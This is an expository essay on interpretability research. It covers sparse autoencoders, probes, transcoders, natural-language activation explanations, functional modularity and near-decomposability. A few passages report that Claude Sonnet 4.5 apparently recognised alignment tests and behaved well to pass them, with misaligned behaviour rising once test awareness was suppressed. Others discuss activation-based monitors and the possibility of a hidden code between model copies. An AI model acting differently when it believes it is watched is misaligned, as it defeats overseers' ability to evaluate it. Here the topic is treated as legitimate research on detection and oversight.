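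Applying a positive theorem to a language model requires knowing how many features are active at once, how their values depend on each other, and whether each feature has a single direction in a single layer. Nobody knows these things for a trained model. Researchers can estimate some of them from a dictionary, but only by assuming the dictionary is correct.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse dictionaries could recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each dictionary the correct size and sparsity. They counted a direction as found if a dictionary entry had a cosine above 0.8 with it (the cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular). When all features were equally frequent, three of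 the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, Top-K, found 99.9%.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but Top-K now recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

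A sparse dictionary can reconstruct activations well without recovering the underlying features, because a long enough list of arbitrary directions can approximate almost any vector. In 100 dimensions, the best match for a given vector among 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.33 with it. Subtracting that component removes about 11% of the vector's squared length. After 20 such steps, each applied to what the previous one left, about a tenth of the original squared length remains.

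The test was hard because k log(d/k) is about 101 and the layer had 100 dimensions. But Top-K succeeded when the features were equally frequent, so the data were enough to determine the directions in that case, and the other three designs failed for another reason.

### How a correct feature disappears from the list

The sparsity penalty can favour a wrong list even with unlimited data. Suppose a layer has four perpendicular feature directions of length 1, for "mentions an animal", "dog", "cat" and "horse", and every sentence about an animal mentions exactly one of the three species. A sentence about a dog then produces the activation w_animal + w_dog.

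The best single entry for a one-entry dictionary is a direction along w_animal + (w_dog + w_cat + w_horse)/3, which is active for all three species and captures two thirds of each vector's squared length. A three-entry dictionary can reconstruct every vector exactly by using one direction per species, such as (w_animal + w_dog)/√2. Enlarging the dictionary has therefore split one general feature into three specific ones.

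The true list would need only four entries, but it represents a sentence about a dog with two entries at value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The species list uses one entry at value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both lists rebuild the vector, so the species list has the lower loss.

Suppose some sentences say only "the animal". The fourth entry will represent w_animal for those sentences. Anyone who inspects it will probably label it "mentions an animal", but it is inactive whenever the animal is a dog, a cat or a horse. This is called absorption, because the specific entries have absorbed part of the general one. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Chanin and others that documents it in trained dictionaries. In a sentence about a dog, switching off the apparent animal entry has no effect, and switching off the dog entry also removes the information that an animal is mentioned.

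The dictionary still contains all the information, since adding the three species entries and dividing by √2 gives the value of "mentions an animal" in every sentence that names a species. But features no longer correspond one-to-one with entries, and a researcher needs that correspondence to identify a feature by pointing at an entry.

### Four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for this correspondence in text whose properties they had chosen. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They could also control how often two properties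 occurred together, for instance by making most science sentences positive.

They trained several kinds of dictionary on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained supervised probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a named property from the activation vector.

The dictionaries looked fairly good on measures based on correlation. Most entries responded to only one concept, and all the concepts were easy to predict from the full list of entries. However, each concept was spread over many entries. When Mueller and colleagues limited how many entries a probe could use, the probe improved little after about ten entries for most dictionaries, but kept improving beyond that for the plain ReLU dictionaries. Splitting would produce this pattern, though they also suggest that a concept such as positive sentiment may have more than one dimension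 in the model itself.

They then tested whether changing an entry would change only its own concept. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense" or "science", they picked the entry with the largest estimated effect on it and set that entry to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured what happened to every concept. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed size of the effects on all values of the other concepts. These are the results for nearly uncorrelated training data:

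| Dictionary | Pythia-70M, mean | Pythia-70M, best | Gemma-2-2B, mean | Gemma-2-2B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of activation vectors. An entry with no side effects would have an infinite selectivity score. There are seven to nine values of other concepts for each target, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that steering moved each of those values about half as much as the target, on average. A second measure, of whether a concept responds only to its own entry, was similarly low.

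Correlations in the training data don't explain this, because raising them to 0.9 changed the overall results little. The probes don't seem to explain it either, since each one performed at chance on the other concepts. Some of the side effects may come from pushing an entry far beyond its usual range. Mueller and colleagues point to another possible cause. Arad and others found that the entries that best detect a concept in the input are not the ones that best control it in the output.

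They also steered two entries at once and found that the combined effect closely matched the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They concluded that the entries affect disjoint subspaces, even though each entry affects several concepts.

Additive effects are weaker evidence of disjointness than this suggests. In the earlier example with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), adding w₁ raises the next layer's reading of feature 2 by 0.6, adding w₂ raises it by 1, and adding both raises it by 1.6. The effects add exactly even though the directions overlap heavily, because a linear readout makes the effects of any two directions add. Additivity does show that the two interventions don't interact. If side effects add, a researcher could measure them and cancel them by steering several entries together.

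These dictionaries concentrate each concept in far fewer numbers than the neurons do, so they do more than relabel the activation vector. But they don't isolate concepts causally, at least not one entry at a time.

### Dictionaries that hardly learn their directions

If training found the network's own features, two runs from different random starts should end with much the same dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Paulo and Belrose, that found that dictionaries depend heavily on the starting weights and other training choices. They also noticed that the loss soon stops improving during training, while many directions are still close to their random starting points, which may explain this sensitivity.

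To see how much the learned directions matter, they built dictionaries that could barely learn them. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder's directions, so that chance largely determined which inputs would activate each entry. A third let the decoder's directions move, but only while they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 to their starting points. They trained these and ordinary dictionaries on 500 million words and word fragments, mainly using Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 entries each. Their headline comparison was as follows:

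| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Constrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting named properties from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row uses the RAVEL benchmark on facts about entities. If a constrained dictionary scores as well on it as a fully trained one, a good score is weak evidence that training found the features the network uses.

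However, the version with a cosine limit is less random than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions in this layer, so a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Within the limit, a direction can still turn enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 to that feature, so a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries can learn a good deal. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the measures but weaker evidence against the dictionaries, which may well have learned something the measures don't detect. Korznikov and colleagues similarly conclude that passing such benchmarks may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

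### A list can be useful without being unique

One can accept all of this and still defend dictionaries as tools for describing activations, and argue that several different dictionaries may be good enough for a given purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the concept "dog" is active in a model doesn't need a guarantee that every other dictionary entry is also a true feature.

Some of Mueller and colleagues' results support this. Probes restricted to about ten entries of a Top-K dictionary did almost as well as probes that used the entire activation vector, and they needed fewer inputs than probes on neurons. Public dictionaries trained on ordinary text did about as well on the four concepts as most of those trained on the generated sentences.

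Better evidence comes from causal tests with transcoders. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations into dictionary entries. Transcoders use such entries to decompose a step of the network's computation, and in a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Researchers can then trace which entries activate which others and show the connections in an attribution graph.

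Šekrst and Geld describe how Lindsey and others tested such a graph. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin", and the graph shows an entry for Texas becoming active before the answer. When the researchers suppressed this entry and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They read the answer from the original model rather than the transcoder, so an entry that corresponded to nothing in the original would probably have failed the test.

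A transcoder imitates a layer, and it can match the layer on ordinary inputs while computing a different function. For example, when two features are each either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) gives the same result as the rule of taking the smaller value. But if an experimenter sets f₁ to 2 and f₂ to 0, the neuron gives 1 and the rule gives 0. The Dallas test supports the claim about Texas, but it doesn't show that the thousands of untested entries are correct.

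Researchers continue to work on dictionaries on this practical basis. In *Circuits Updates* in June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and proposed a version that averages activations over a whole conversation turn.

A more radical objection is that researchers may not need to untangle the network. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and attributes those examples to the model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no increase in model size or data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This seriously challenges the original examples, but a neuron whose strongest activations make sense may still carry other information at lower ones, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found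 in language models.

### Looking for one property at a time

Large companies have moved some of their effort away from complete lists of features. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, describes sparse autoencoders as the focus of their earlier work on language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring them requires looking inside.

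A supervised probe is the simplest alternative to a list, because training one requires only examples with and without the property. Mueller and colleagues found that probes identified the four concepts much better than any dictionary did, and they recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance what to look for. However, probes also began to mix up the concepts when correlations in the training data exceeded about 0.5.

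On the six-level scale, an accurate probe shows that a property is encoded and readable, but showing that the network uses the property requires changing the activation.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where such a change mattered in practice. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a list of the model's other features. The result is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but not that it represents only test awareness, since subtracting it might also have disturbed something else that prevents misaligned behaviour.

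Probes find only features that someone thought to name, while the Jacobian lens can find more because it uses the model's own vocabulary as its list of concepts. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output number responds to a small change in each input number. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the lens averages Jacobians over many text positions to get one linear map per layer for reading out concepts. Their modified version groups similar activations, computes a map for each group, and largely discards the groups that produce poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

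A map built from responses is more closely tied to causes than one built from correlations, although an average over many contexts can be wrong for any particular one. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* also reports direct causal evidence that the model uses the concepts the lens reads to reason when an answer takes several steps.

### Turning an activation vector into sentences

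Other methods produce whole sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training requires examples with known answers, such as activations from a conversation whose instructions the researchers wrote.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. They use two modified copies of the model under study:

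1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the new vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

This is an autoencoder with English text in the middle instead of a list of numbers. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the preceding text, which is enough to explain 30–40% of the variance in activations. Further training raised this to 60–80% for three Claude models.

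The reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so training could in principle produce a private code between the two copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular source. The descriptions were right more often about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were right more often than those that appeared once. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved.

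### What the reconstruction score can support

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that this tests only whether the text identifies the activation. Suppose a description reads "the text is in French, and the model is about to switch to English". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The score can then stay the same even if the second half is false, because it doesn't depend on what the model does next.

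Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that closeness to the right activation explains both findings, so the first may not show that the score tracks truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims such as "the model is about to switch to English".

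Rebuilding a single vector also fails to distinguish some descriptions that mean different things. Suppose one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same error, so both descriptions get the same reward. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore train the verbalizer with a model of all the activations that fit a description. In three families of open models, this kept the descriptions useful and slowed the growth of false claims.

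Chance agreement can also inflate the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by using the similarity between the reconstructions and the wrong activations as a baseline. If the baseline is 0.6, a score of 0.8 is only halfway from chance to a perfect score. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead keeps the candidate concepts fixed and swaps in a different activation. If the ranking of the candidates doesn't change, the reading probably comes from the reader's own prior.

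These checks can show that an activation encodes certain information, which is the lowest claim on the scale. They don't recover a feature's direction, and they don't isolate a single feature, because a description usually mixes several themes.

### Editing the description

Showing that a model uses what a description mentions requires intervening on the activation, and the reconstructor makes this possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". They then edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half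 the time.

The added vector may have only made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at one position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect.

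Both experiments support a causal claim about a direction, but it is less clear that they support the verbalizer's original description. The added vector depends on how the reconstructor translates two pieces of text, and a researcher could write both pieces without using the verbalizer. If the reconstructor translates text into directions well, the edit would work even if the verbalizer's description of the activation was wrong. To confirm that the model was planning to write "rabbit", a researcher would also want to remove that content without adding content about a mouse, and see the rhyme disappear. Šekrst and Geld add that the state behind the even numbers could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and the same edit would affect all three.

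Independent evidence sometimes supports particular findings. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph then showed that a dictionary entry for "ends with 91" was active before the tool call, and that this earlier answer had a stronger influence than the tool's result. The dictionary confirmed a reading made without it, which is a good reason to use both methods.

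Such confirmation is hardest to get in the cases where people most want it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to measure whether a model internally represents that it may be in a test, even when its output doesn't mention this. The measure rose on test material and fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would change in the same way if the model were only detecting artificial-looking prompts. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on text translations of this kind, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

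## Modularity as separable function in shared neurons

A researcher who can't isolate a feature may still be able to isolate the computation it belongs to. Suppose damaging one part of a language model's activity ruins its handling of grammar but not of meaning, and damaging another part does the reverse. Grammar and meaning would then be separable, even if every neuron took part in both. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that such separability is common in networks whose neurons are not specialised, and call it functional modularity. It is less clear whether this helps identify features, partly because people use the word "modularity" for several things.

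### Four meanings of modularity

Apart from propositional modularity, which concerns single beliefs, "modularity" has at least four meanings. The best known in psychology comes from Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1983 that the mind contains special-purpose faculties, such as one for understanding speech. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, summarises a Fodor module as hard-wired, innate and informationally encapsulated. An encapsulated module uses only its own restricted information, which is why a visual illusion persists after we learn that it is one. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, adds that a component can have these properties to varying degrees. He also describes a looser notion, in which a module is any component that makes a somewhat independent contribution, like one unit of a stereo system. The features inside a Fodor module need not be isolated from each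 other, even though the module itself must be shielded from outside information.

A neuroscientist may instead call a network modular when different tasks use disjoint groups of neurons. Under this definition, a single feature does not need its own neurons, since all the neurons within a group may be polysemantic.

Functional modularity means that one intervention can disrupt a computation while sparing another, and a second intervention can do the reverse. If the interventions use linear maps, the two computations must depend on linearly independent subspaces. This separates the two groups of features geometrically, but doesn't isolate the features within either group. Functional modularity also involves some causal isolation, but only between the two computations and only when an intervention removes something.

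The philosopher James Woodward uses "modularity" for the requirement that each causal relation in a causal model can be changed without changing the others. Geiger and colleagues define "modular features" in a similar way. In one of their examples, a single variable holds a whole number and each intervention sets one of its digits. For instance, setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 gives 492 and leaves the other digits unchanged. The digits therefore behave like separate variables, although one variable stores them all.

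Woodward's requirement is somewhat weaker than causal isolation. The neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) violates causal isolation, because switching off feature 1 cancels the effect of feature 2. But feature 2 keeps its value and the neuron still computes the same function, so Woodward's requirement holds. Three features 120 degrees apart in a plane violate even this weaker requirement, because setting one can change the readings of the others.

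### Separating two computations with a linear map

Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that recodes a network's activation vector h into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

Block A should support one computation and block B another, and the third block holds everything else. They compare three families of matrices, each of which contains the one before it:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
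- A rotation can mix all the neurons, but the blocks stay perpendicular.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so the blocks can lie at other angles. A penalty on the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch discourages extreme distortion.

They trained Q in two ways. Some of their networks were recurrent, meaning they process an input step by step and carry a hidden state between steps. For these, they trained Q so that a linear readout from block A would produce the right answers to task A, and a linear readout from block B would produce the right answers to task B. This makes each block sufficient for its own task but doesn't prevent it from also containing information about the other task.

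For pretrained vision and language models, training used examples that share one property and differ in another. For instance, it pulled two pictures of the same scene in different painting styles closer together in the content block, and pictures of different scenes in the same style closer together in the style block. For language models, the two properties were a sentence's meaning and its grammatical structure.

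To test a recurrent network causally, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. In one task, the network receives noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a cue tells it which of the two to judge. These are the average accuracies with an invertible linear map:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
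| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Everything else | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Removing either of the two task blocks mostly harms that block's own task, a pattern called a double dissociation. To measure its strength, Saha and colleagues take the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtract the larger of the two unintended drops, counting negative results as 0. Here the intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is stronger than it may look, because guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so removing a block can hardly lower accuracy by more than 0.37.

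Their main experiment used networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to pick the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Earlier work by Yang and others had found clusters of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. The index for these two tasks was as follows:

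| How the blocks were formed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The most important result comes from the tanh networks, where searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation or a linear map separated the tasks fairly well. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation, even though every rotation is an invertible linear map. Training evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low score is only weak evidence that two computations can't be separated.

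In the motion and colour networks, groups of neurons and rotations both scored close to zero at every block size, and only a general linear map worked. This can happen when the two computations use directions that are linearly independent but not perpendicular, like w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (1, 2) in the earlier example. Distributed alignment search is usually restricted to rotations, so it could miss separable computations.

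Even linear maps didn't separate every pair of tasks. In one pair, the tasks differed only by a delay added to the second, and in another, they shared the same core comparison. For both pairs, the index stayed at or below about 0.05 with every linear map that Saha and colleagues tried.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

The paper's abstract states that vision and language models also dissociate under ablation, but the tests on them, including those in the appendices, measure retrieval instead. For the image model Swin-Base, Saha and colleagues combined 100 scenes with 100 styles and looked up each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. With an invertible map, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was about 7 for a rotation and 1.1 for a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3,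 2.6 and 1.0. The ResNets, an older family of image models, were an exception, with ratios below 1.3 even for invertible maps.

Similar tests separated grammar from meaning in three language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Rotations and invertible maps again did far better than permutations.

On the six-level scale, these results show that the properties can be read from separate blocks, but not that the models use those blocks, since nobody removed one and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. Saha and colleagues suggest this test as a next step. They also found that the style block predicts activity in early areas of the human visual cortex better than the content block does, and that the reverse holds in higher areas. The blocks were trained without brain data, so this result makes the division more credible, but it is still a correlation.

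The motion and colour networks show that a direction can predict a variable well even when the network's accuracy hardly depends on that direction. Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the motion and colour evidence with an R² of 0.77 and 0.76, respectively. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### What a double dissociation proves

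Double dissociations have a long history in the study of brain damage. Patient HM could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Patient KF formed lasting memories normally, but when he heard two digits he could recall only the first. One patient alone would not be enough to separate the two kinds of memory, because both tasks may rely on a shared system and one may demand more of it. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which may prevent running but not walking. A second patient with the opposite pattern seems to rule out that explanation.

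Davies explains that it does so only if each patient does better on a different task and also outperforms the other patient on one of the tasks. Suppose both tasks depend on one system. After mild damage, one patient scores 95% on task 1 and 60% on task 2. After severe damage, another scores 5% on task 1 and 20% on task 2. Each patient does better on a different task, but a single system explains both patterns if task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses. The requirement to outperform the other patient excludes this case, because the first patient scores higher on both tasks. Any positive score on Saha and colleagues' index meets this requirement, because removing each block must harm that block's own task more than removing the other block does.

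Even a proper crossover doesn't imply separate modules. Damage to the visual cortex can leave one patient unable to see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another unable to see at 15 degrees. Few people would say the two places belong to different modules, since they are parts of one continuous map.

In 1995, David Plaut reported a double dissociation in a network that read words via their meanings. No part of the network was specific to concrete or abstract words. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to a set of "clean-up" units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but in different proportions. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete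 words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones.

Bullinaria replied that the disagreement was mainly about what "module" means, since the two damaged places contributed differently to the two kinds of word. He also warned that in a small network, a single neuron can matter so much that it acts as a module. He and Nick Chater had found that apparent double dissociations disappeared in larger networks.

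However, Bullinaria produced a crossover in a fully distributed network with 100 hidden units. He trained it on regular and irregular items, showing it each irregular item about 30 times as often as each regular one. Regularity and frequency both protect items against damage, but at different rates. With this balance and two kinds of damage, he could impair either type of item more than the other. Double dissociation is therefore possible without modules, though he had to choose the training frequencies and types of damage to produce it.

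Malharin and colleagues used a simpler setup, a network with only letter units and meaning units and no hidden layer. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each and deleted random connections from the copies. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite pattern. Two random lesions of the same pathway could therefore produce opposite deficits. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) had proposed that such results are the two tails of a bell curve, so anyone who tests enough lesions will find some at each end.

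Damage can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal its modules. Redundancy can hide a module too. In one model of reading aloud that Davies discusses, a route through word meanings helps pronounce irregular words such as "pint". Removing this route may do no harm, because the more direct route from spelling to sound may have learned the same words.

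Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, is not a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits. Davies largely agrees, but he denies that the method ever relied on a stronger principle. In his view, a double dissociation supports separate modules to the extent that they explain it better than the alternatives do. That seems right, so the case for modules in neural networks depends on how well researchers have ruled out the alternatives.

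### Blocks chosen because they dissociate

The bell-curve objection looks more serious for a trained matrix than for brain injuries, because training searches through a vast number of lesions. The training loss rewards only sufficiency, but Saha and colleagues also evaluated an approximation to the dissociation index every 100 rounds of training and kept the version that scored best. They measured the final results on new trials, so lucky trials can't explain the scores, but a lesion that happens to suit one network would still work on new trials.

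The controls answer much of this objection. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The shuffled answers are the better control because they test whether the search itself creates dissociations where none exist, and the low average shows that it doesn't.

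Neither control rules out Plaut's explanation that two tasks share machinery but rely more heavily on different parts of it. With shuffled answers, there is no real task for a block to support. In the overlapping pairs, one task needs nearly everything the other needs, so we wouldn't expect a double dissociation under any explanation. A better control would be to apply the method to a network like Plaut's and see whether it finds two separable computations.

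If it did, the two computations would count as functionally modular, because the definition covers only what interventions can do. That would not show that the network has a separate mechanism for each.

A block can also pass these tests without containing the mechanism. The three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Removing the component along the misleading diagonal (1, 1, 0) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to −x + x = 0. A linear readout can also recover x from the diagonal. The diagonal therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, and removing it would leave any computation in other units intact. A double dissociation is good evidence that a block gives selective control over a computation, but weaker evidence that the computation normally runs through that block.

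### Modules and features

Two computations can be separable while the features inside each remain superposed. In the hypothetical network for rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, removing the plane that holds the hand game spares the coin toss, and removing the line that holds the coin toss spares the hand game. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the three hand-game features still share two dimensions. Finding the plane narrows the search, because someone looking for "rock" can then ignore heads and tails.

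The motion block is a real example of the same gap. The dissociation was close to full strength once each block had about 15 dimensions, so the experiment located the computation fairly precisely in a 256-dimensional space, but it didn't identify which features those 15 dimensions hold. The most obvious candidate, the single direction that best predicts motion, was unnecessary for the task.

Conversely, a feature may be identifiable even if no module contains it. A language model might use an "in French" feature to choose words, place accents and identify a text's language. Removing the feature would impair all three, so a test for selective damage would not assign it to any one of them. But its many uses make it easier to identify by its causal role, because changing the right direction should affect all three, and most wrong candidates would fail to affect at least one.

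Saha and colleagues' own results suggest that such shared material exists. Removing everything outside the motion and colour blocks lowered accuracy on each task by about 15 percentage points. They conclude that the remainder supports both tasks or holds redundant information about them. A search for double dissociations sets this remainder aside, but it may contain features that other methods could identify.

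Functional modularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying a feature. Woodward's requirement is more plausibly necessary, because without it a researcher can't tell which feature caused an effect. But requiring it to hold on every input is too strict. Three features at 120 degrees to one another violate it, but if they are sparse, switching one on rarely disturbs the others. For a claim about what a feature does on ordinary inputs, it seems enough for the requirement to hold on nearly all of them.

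## Near-decomposability and the size of interference

If researchers can identify a feature when changing it rarely disturbs the others, the size and frequency of those disturbances matter. Herbert Simon studied a similar problem in organisms, firms and economies, whose parts are never fully independent either. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". In a thin gas, one can treat each molecule as if the others did not exist. This becomes less accurate as the gas gets denser, but for a while it remains a good first approximation.

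### Rooms, cubicles and two speeds

Simon's main example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room soon even out, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature.

The smallest such building has two rooms with two cubicles each. Let a₁ and a₂ be the temperatures in room A, and b₁ and b₂ those in room B. Heat flows at a rate of 1 per degree of difference between cubicles in the same room, and at a rate of 0.01 between a₁ and b₁ and between a₂ and b₂. The first cubicle then follows

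rate of change of a₁ = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁)

and the other three follow similar equations. Subtracting the equations for cubicles in the same room shows that the differences inside rooms shrink at a rate of about 2, that is, in proportion to e^(−2t). Averaging within each room and then subtracting shows that the difference between rooms shrinks at a rate of only 0.02. If a₁ starts at 100 degrees and the rest at 0, the temperatures are:

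| Time | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

This illustrates the two consequences that Simon draws. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, so by time 3 room A has settled almost as it would have without room B. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in aggregate. Room B's average would have followed the same path if both cubicles in room A had started at 50 degrees, so one thermometer per room is enough. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) gives the general result that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

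Simon admits that very few conceivable systems have this property, though he thinks it is common in nature. In economics, he notes, most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption is an exception that needs separate treatment because it has strong links to nearly all of them.

The same article uses an example to show how independence makes parts easier to find. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so finding the combination by blind search takes about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, one can solve the dials separately in about 500 attempts altogether. Looking for features one at a time assumes that each feature gives off something like this click, a signal that interference makes harder to detect.

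### Parts that only work together

Philosophers of science later used near-decomposability to explain what counts as a part of a mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a component as a collection of things that interact more, or more intensely, with each other than with anything outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces this tradition from Simon to Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity*, which studies two strategies that biologists use. Decomposition divides a system into functional and structural components, and localisation assigns particular functions to particular structures.

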